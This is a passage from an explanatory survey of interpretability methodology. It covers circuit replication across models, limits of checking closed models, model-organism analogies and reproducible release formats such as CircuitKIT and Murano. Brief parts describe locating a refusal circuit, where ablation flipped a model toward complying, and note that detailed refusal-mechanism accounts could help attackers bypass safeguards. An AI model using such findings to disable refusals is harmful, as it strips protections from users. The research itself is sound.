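Recent work on open models is smaller in scale but easier to check. A study by He and colleagues tested claims about seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing, they registered 223 claims about circuits and the number of interventions they expected each to need. They certified 220, meaning the evidence kept the chance of a false claim within a preset limit. They also certified a claim about a mechanism for refusing requests.

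The certified circuits still varied between models. Two models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, recalled a set of facts with 100% accuracy, but one needed exactly two heads and the other exactly three. The certificates make it unlikely that this difference is only noise. They apply to He and colleagues' chosen definition of a circuit and don't show what the heads compute.

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tries to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller model's, which avoids a full circuit search on the larger model. It takes an importance score for each component in the smaller model, then learns a matrix that converts these into scores for the larger one. Training favours a conversion that preserves the larger model's behaviour and uses few components.

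Good predictions would not prove that the two models share an algorithm, because the matrix is also trained on the second model and could identify useful components with little information from the first. Shuffling the first model's scores before training would test this. If the predictions stayed just as good, the original circuit would have contributed nothing to them.

### What outsiders can check when the weights are closed

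Nobody outside DeepMind could repeat the patching experiments on Chinchilla, and the same is true of Anthropic's work on Claude. NDIF does not help, since it hosts only models whose weights are available. Outsiders can still do three things:

- test whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts on new prompts;
- apply the same method to open models, as the Second Look fellows did with Lindsey's experiment;
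- check that the published graphs, numbers and examples agree with one another.

Some providers return probabilities for the most likely next tokens. If both names in an IOI prompt are on the list, an outsider can subtract one log probability from the other to get the logit difference. But they can't patch or ablate anything, try another replacement value, or look for parts of the model that the explanation leaves out.

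He and colleagues show how serious this limit can be. They built two small networks of on–off units that give the same outputs with the same probabilities after a fixed delay, although one feeds signals back into itself and the other only passes them forward. No number of input-output tests at that delay can tell them apart, but recording from one internal unit would be expected to give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

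The example is artificial, but it shows why behavioural evidence is better at refuting an explanation of a closed model than confirming it. If a clear prediction fails, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, but if it succeeds, a different mechanism may have produced the same answer.

Developers also have reasons not to publish everything. Barez and colleagues point out that a detailed account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help attackers bypass the refusal mechanism, although openness also lets independent researchers find faults. A developer could instead run outsiders' experiments on its own servers and return only the results. Outsiders could then test new ablations without having the weights, but they would have to trust that the developer ran the right model.

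### The case for a shared test model

Researchers could find mistakes in earlier work because they studied the same model, with the same weights and nearly the same prompts. McDougall and colleagues corrected the role of a negative name mover, Miller and colleagues showed how much the IOI score depends on the ablation, and later studies revised the explanation of the backup heads. If each group had studied a different model, nobody could have told whether a new result corrected the old one or only described another network.

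A well-studied model is also useful for testing a new method. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and tested them on the Greater-Than task, because researchers already knew that its circuit depends heavily on MLPs. If the transcoders had missed the MLPs' role, the transcoders would probably have been at fault, whereas on an unstudied task the same result could have meant that the MLPs weren't involved.

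Small models also allow more thorough tests. He and colleagues tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in each of their six GPT-2 models on 2,048 pairs of prompts, or about 34 million interventions per model. The same search on a model a thousand times larger would take far more compute.

### How far the comparison with biology goes

Defenders of this approach often compare GPT-2 small to the fruit fly or the mouse. Biologists also concentrate on a few such species, called model organisms, for convenience. Philosophers disagree about what these organisms are for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms*. Ankeny and Leonelli argue that a model organism needs a broad scope (the range of species it can stand for) and a clear target (what it is supposed to show about them). Others see model organisms mainly as tools for developing techniques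 and knowledge that biologists can use elsewhere.

GPT-2 small is useful for developing methods such as activation patching and path patching, which work on many other transformers whatever their circuits look like. It is less certain how well GPT-2 small represents other language models. The claim that transformers of many sizes copy names with attention heads is specific and has some support from other models. The broader claim that GPT-2 small shows how language models reason is vague and lacks that support.

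*Exploration and perspectival modelling with model organisms* (2024) similarly argues that concentrating on a few organisms in developmental biology is efficient but can damage what scientists learn if they expect those organisms to represent too much. *Model Organisms*, a book review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that laboratory organisms are artificially uniform, so they may be poor guides to humans, who vary a great deal and respond to their surroundings.

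This problem is worse for GPT-2 small than for laboratory mice. Mice are different individuals, but every copy of GPT-2 small has identical weights, so repeating an experiment on it a hundred times is like studying one mouse a hundred times. The five sister models that He and colleagues tested are more like a small group of mice, and they differed from GPT-2 small on the first property measured.

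Biologists can extrapolate from mice to humans partly because both inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. Current language models did not inherit GPT-2's weights, so any similarity has to come from similar designs, data and training goals. Medical researchers often use mice because they can't do the same experiment on people, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat a GPT-2 experiment on a larger open model, so interpretability researchers have less excuse for leaving the extrapolation untested.

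### Choosing a second and a third model

A second model should differ from the first in the feature most likely to break the claim, and in as little else as possible. A third should resemble the models that the conclusion is meant to cover. If the finding fails in the second model, the changed feature is the first explanation to test. If it fails only in the third, testing an intermediate model can narrow down the cause.

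| What the claim is about | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|
| How many heads do a job | another random seed of the same architecture | a model of similar size from another family |
| How heads use position | Pythia-160M, which has rotary encoding | Llama 3.1 8B, which also has grouped-query attention |
| What individual MLP neurons do | Pythia-160M, which has ordinary MLPs but different training data | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has gated MLPs |
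| A behaviour learned in post-training | the base version of the same model | an instruction-tuned model from another family |
| Whether a search method works on current models | Llama 3.1 8B | a mixture-of-experts model |

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a study of how models choose between a known fact and a false statement in the prompt. The original study used GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. The repeat added Llama 3.1 8B and ran all three through TransformerLens. Llama was a useful addition because it has gated MLPs and grouped-query attention, which the other two lack, whereas using three sizes of GPT-2 would have tested only scale.

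Each model must also be able to do the task. Mueller and colleagues require good performance on the corrupted prompts as well as the clean ones, since a circuit has little meaning if the model fails the task. The tokenizer can change the task too. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so the two-digit answers in Greater-Than are no longer single tokens, and researchers need a new measure before they compare neurons.

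Testing a finding on three models can show that it is fragile, but it can't establish that the finding holds generally. If a finding held in only 37% of all models, three models picked at random would still all show it about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Researchers also don't pick models at random, and the models with good tools tend to resemble one another. The conclusion should therefore name the models tested and the features they share, such as "dense models with up to 8 billion parameters", rather than refer to language models in general.

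## Releasing an analysis that others can load, check and extend

Other researchers can test a finding on more models only if they can first run the original analysis, and a paper alone often leaves out something they need. For example, Seth and colleagues show a short CircuitKIT run that uses EAP-IG to search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit's ablation score is 0.33, but another run in the paper with the same model, task and algorithm scores 0.70.

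The two circuits probably differ in size. The first has 46 of GPT-2 small's 156 components, or 30%. The second run used a "sparsity" setting of 0.3, which kept 70% of the components in another of the paper's experiments. The code for the first run sets neither the sparsity nor the number of prompts, so the run must have used the library's defaults. A published list of each circuit's components would show whether their sizes differ.

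### What to include

| Item | What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | name, exact revision, tokenizer and numerical precision | the files behind a model's name can change |
| Software | every package version and the commit of the analysis code | an update can change the results without an error |
| Prompts | the final clean and corrupted prompts, the program that generated them, and its seed | a rewritten generator may produce a different task |
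| Circuit | a text file of heads or edges, with token positions and the numbering convention | readers have to copy head numbers from a figure |
| Ablation | all six choices, plus the prompts behind any averages | nobody can compare the score with another one |
| Scores | one per prompt, before any averaging or clipping | an average can hide failures |
| Negative results | interventions that failed and settings that produced no circuit | others repeat the same failures |
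| Test | a script that recomputes one headline number | users can't tell whether their copy works |
| Licence | terms for the code and the data | others may have no right to reuse them |

A release needs the list of prompts actually used as well as the generator, because software may drop some of the prompts. Seth and colleagues gave CircuitKIT 334 rows of harmless and harmful requests, and it discarded 69 because the clean and corrupted versions had different lengths. Anyone who scored the circuit on all 334 rows would be running a different test from theirs.

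The same experiment shows why raw scores matter. The researchers looked for the circuit that makes a small Qwen model refuse harmful requests. When they patched everything outside the circuit with corrupted values, the circuit recovered 85% of the model's preference for refusing. When they set everything outside it to zero, the score was −2.61, meaning the model now preferred to comply. Many programs clip scores to between 0 and 1, which would turn this score into 0, hiding the reversal and suggesting that the circuit had no effect.

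### An example with twelve edges

Wang and colleagues claimed that the four S-inhibition heads act on the three name movers through their queries. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 edges, all at the last token. A release of this small circuit could centre on one file, `circuit.json`:

```json
{
  "model": {"id": "openai-community/gpt2",
            "revision": "full commit hash", "dtype": "float32"},
  "environment": "requirements.lock",
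  "prompts": {"data": "prompts.jsonl", "generator": "make_prompts.py",
              "seed": 0, "start_token": false},
  "numbering": "layers and heads start at 0",
  "senders": ["L7.self_attn.h3@p-1", "L7.self_attn.h9@p-1",
              "L8.self_attn.h6@p-1", "L8.self_attn.h10@p-1"],
  "receivers": ["L9.self_attn.h6.Q@p-1", "L9.self_attn.h9.Q@p-1",
                "L10.self_attn.h0.Q@p-1"],
  "edges": "all sender-receiver pairs",
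  "ablation": {"method": "path patching",
               "replacement": "value from the paired corrupted prompt",
               "other_heads": "fixed at clean values",
               "mlps": "recomputed"},
  "clean_logit_difference": 3.484,
  "effects_percent_of_gap": {"9.6": 4.9, "9.9": -28.9, "10.0": -22.8},
  "scores_per_prompt": "scores.csv"
}
```

The logit difference and the three effects come from the IOI reproduction by Bayat Makou and colleagues, while the other settings and the file names are illustrative. Head 9.6 stays in the file even though its effect has the opposite sign to the other two. Omitting it would make the circuit look tidier but hide an exception that someone else might explain.

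A second file holds the tests. Here `analysis` stands for the release's own code:

```python
import json
from pytest import approx
from analysis import load_model, clean_score, patch_queries

release = json.load(open("circuit.json"))
model = load_model(release)

def test_baseline():
    assert clean_score(model, release) == approx(3.484, abs=0.001)

def test_headline():
    effect = patch_queries(model, release, "L9.self_attn.h9.Q@p-1")
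    assert effect == approx(-28.9, abs=0.1)
```

The baseline test comes first because a wrong model or prompt file would make the second result meaningless. The tolerances can be small because the prompts are fixed and only rounding should cause differences. Someone who generates new prompts needs a wider tolerance, based on the standard error.

Before publishing, the researcher should also check that the main test can fail. Replacing the four senders with random heads from the same layers should change the effect. If the test still passes, the code may be ignoring the list of heads.

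### CircuitKIT's record of scores

If each project invents its own version of `circuit.json`, the same program can't load circuits from different projects. CircuitKIT, released in July 2026, addresses this with a standard record called CircuitScores. According to Seth and colleagues, the record holds the task, the model's name, the search algorithm and its settings, the level of detail, and a score for each component or neuron.

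All of CircuitKIT's search algorithms write this record, and its tools for evaluating and applying circuits read it. A researcher can therefore search once, save the result, and reload it to score the circuit or prune the model by different amounts. The settings for a whole run also fit in a short text file, so anyone with the file and the library can repeat the run with one command.

Converting results from different methods to one format can lose information. ACDC returns a variable number of edges, which CircuitKIT converts into a fixed number of components. On IOI, ACDC's top 15 components after conversion included two of the 15 published heads used for comparison, while EAP's top 15 included nine. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor result to the conversion, not the search. The fields they list also omit token positions and the model's exact revision, so a release needs to supply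 these separately.

A record that loads into an application may still be poorly suited to it. Seth and colleagues used scores from different methods to choose 30% of the heads and MLPs to remove from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, then tested the model on yes-or-no questions. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with IBCircuit's scores and 57.1% with EAP-IG's, not much more than the 51.9% it kept when they chose at random.

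Among ten selection methods, those with higher patching faithfulness tended to preserve less accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78). This result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, but it is a good reason to state what a circuit has been tested for. In 16 fine-tuning comparisons, training only the parameters that the scores ranked highest was no better on average than training a random set of the same size.

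CircuitKIT has two practical limits:

- **It depends on TransformerLens 2.** Until its developers add their planned support for version 3, anyone who uses TransformerBridge needs a separate software environment for CircuitKIT.
- **Its code is source-available, not open source.** The licence allows free use for research, evaluation, education and auditing. It forbids commercial exploitation and any use that weakens the safety behaviour of deployed models. Companies can ask for a separate commercial licence.

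If other people can open a release only with CircuitKIT, these limits apply to them too. Publishing a plain text copy of the circuit avoids this.

### Murano's steps and addresses

Murano, which followed in August 2026, standardizes the steps of an analysis instead of the finished circuit. Each step declares the named results it takes as input and those it produces. For example, one step might record activations and store them under a name, and the next might look up that name and compute a logit difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed 17 statements in Murano and 35 in nnsight for their sweep over attention heads, though they say such counts don't measure how easy the code is to use or reproduce.

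Murano checks before each step that the inputs exist and have the declared type. It can also check a whole pipeline without running the model, which catches a misnamed result before a long experiment starts. It doesn't check that a step's output has the type it declared, so some mistakes appear only when a later step tries to use that output.

The example release borrows Murano's way of naming components. The address `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` has five parts:

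| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `L5` | layer 5 |
| `self_attn` | the attention module |
| `h3` | head 3 |
| `Q` | the head's query |
| `p-1` | the last token, counting back from the end |

Counting positions from the end is useful when prompts have different lengths, but Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that positions depend on tokenization and padding. If the software pads short prompts on the right, the last position holds a padding token instead of the last word.

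Operations differ in which addresses they accept. Only path patching can use the `Q` part, and other operations that target components reject it. The step that records activations takes the layer, module and position as separate arguments. Murano stores less common module names exactly as the user writes them, so an address that includes one may work for GPT-2 but not for Llama.

Saved results also need checking, because Murano saves only the types of result that it has a method for and skips the rest. It warns about most skipped objects but not about simple values, so a main score stored as a plain number could be missing from the saved files without warning.

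| | CircuitKIT | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| What it standardizes | scores for components and neurons | steps, their results, and component addresses |
| How it accesses models | TransformerLens 2 | nnterp and nnsight |
| How to repeat a run | settings file or Python code | Python code |
| Licence | source-available | open source |
| Better suited to | comparing search algorithms and applying their scores | sharing an analysis with several interventions |

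Neither paper describes a way to convert one format into the other. Murano builds on nnterp, so it avoids CircuitKIT's dependence on TransformerLens. But nnterp is Murano's only way to access models, so a fault in nnterp or nnsight would affect every Murano analysis.

### What changes in TransformerLens mean for old notebooks

A release can also stop working because it depends on software that someone else maintains. TransformerLens has changed primary maintainers twice in about two years. According to the TransformerLens 2.0 announcement, a new maintainer took over part-time and, with other contributors, merged about 30 proposed changes in the first month, many of them long-delayed. He later had to step back, and Larson replaced him in February 2026. A request for outside funding for the work on TransformerBridge appears in Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*.

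Version 3.0 came out two months after the second handover, so the change did not halt development. It did bring a new interface, and the maintainers plan to remove much of the old one:

| Old code | In version 3 | In the next major version |
|---|---|---|
| the HookedTransformer class | works but is deprecated | removal planned |
| short model names such as `gpt2` | work in TransformerBridge with a warning | removal planned |
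| old hook names such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | work as aliases | possible removal |
| the `cache_all` function | already gone | gone |

The first row is in some doubt because TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that HookedTransformer "will be removed in the next major version". Larson describes the removal as an intention and promises to tell users if and when the maintainers make an official decision. Neither source gives a date for the removal.

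The removal would affect circuit-tracer as well as notebooks. The library's default backend inherits from HookedTransformer, according to circuit-tracer's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. Its developers would have to change that backend or rely on the alternative, which uses nnsight.

Many old notebooks also don't record which library version they need. A copy of TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* on a third-party site, for example, installs the library from its code repository without specifying a version. Anyone who runs it now gets the current code, which may not be what the notebook was written for.

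The simplest way to preserve an old result is to keep using the original version of TransformerLens, for example by installing it with `pip install "transformer-lens==2.18.*"`. The notebook should then give its original numbers, but users can't study newer models that only version 3 supports. Moving the code to TransformerBridge lets them study those models but may change the results.

It is best to run the headline test in the old environment before moving the code, then run it again afterwards. If the second run fails, a likely cause is that the code depends on the old weight processing. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* says that most research code written for HookedTransformer assumes this processing, including code that measures the length of the residual-stream vector.

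### Reviewing results after publication

A release lets other people find mistakes, but they also need somewhere to report them. Lan and colleagues point out that many useful corrections are in forum comments, social media threads and private messages, where later readers may never find them. They propose a system with three parts:

1. **Continuous review.** Researchers post reproductions, failed experiments, partial results and criticisms on a shared platform at any time. Each contribution appears on its author's profile, so that people get credit for checking work as well as for publishing it.
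2. **Community guidelines.** Anyone can propose a guideline, such as running a particular test on every circuit. Others argue for or against it with links to experiments, and the text can change as evidence comes in.
3. **Claim tracking.** Each claim links to the specific results and assumptions it depends on. If one of these turns out to be false, the system marks the claim as doubtful and alerts the people who follow it.

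This would supplement peer review, not replace it.

The twelve-edge release shows how claim tracking could help. The measured effect of −28.9% depends on the model, the prompts and the code. The explanation that the S-inhibition heads stop the model from copying "John" also depends on the claim that name movers copy whatever name they attend to. If someone disproved that claim, the explanation would need to change but the measurement would still stand. A citation to the whole IOI paper would not show that only the explanation depends on the copying claim.

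These links are useful even without a single confidence score, which is harder to produce. Lan and colleagues suggest using probabilistic logic to estimate how well supported a claim is, with people making the final judgement. If a conclusion needs three independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 73%. But claims tested on the same prompts in the same model can all fail for the same reason, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer.

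The platform is only a proposal. Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited users or run a trial, and the platform would need many active reviewers to be useful. Smaller projects cover parts of the idea. Neuronpedia has launched a crowdsourced directory of interpretability tools and projects, and its blog lists an early version of a tool for replicating interpretability papers.

### Can a checklist give false assurance?

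An analysis can meet every requirement on a checklist and still be wrong. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of a model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors have the exact model, code and prompts, and they reproduce the main plots. They then find that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one. A headline test would not have caught this, because it checks only whether the code still gives the published number.

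The risk is greater if the checker only reads the paper. Lan and colleagues built a simple tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit contains evidence for each of ten points. A toy explanation of the IOI task passed eight, including sufficiency and robustness, and failed the two about random seeds and ties during pruning. The tool doesn't rerun any experiments, so an explanation could also pass by describing a test that nobody ran.

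Lan and colleagues accept that passing an audit doesn't prove a study right, and they want guidelines to be one consideration among several. This is reasonable for researchers who read the details, but a hospital or regulator may see only that a study passed. Reporting the result of each check, and whether the checker reran it or only read about it, would be more informative than a single pass or fail.

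### Is it too early for standards?

Another objection is that the field is too young to standardize its methods. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can start as drafts and change over time, and that waiting will leave a larger and more varied body of work to organize. They also expect general techniques such as activation patching to last, even as particular tools are replaced.

The objection is stronger against rules about which method to use than against rules about what to report. A rule about methods written in 2022 might have required the original IOI faithfulness test, two years before Miller and colleagues showed its weaknesses. A rule requiring researchers to report their ablation settings would have made that later work easier.

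In one of their suggested audit steps, Lan and colleagues give the logit difference as an example of a better measure than raw probability. The logit difference works for IOI but not for Greater-Than, which has many right answers.

Biology offers a precedent for starting with reporting standards. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a 2001 standard that lists the minimum information other scientists need to interpret and repeat a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. Interpretability researchers could adopt a similar standard now, while still debating which ablation or measure to use.

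Researchers can also start without a new platform, because a public code repository already lets readers report errors, propose corrections and see what changed between versions. If someone finds a mistake in a released circuit, its authors can publish a corrected version under a new version number and keep the old one available, so that readers of earlier papers can still see which circuit those papers used.
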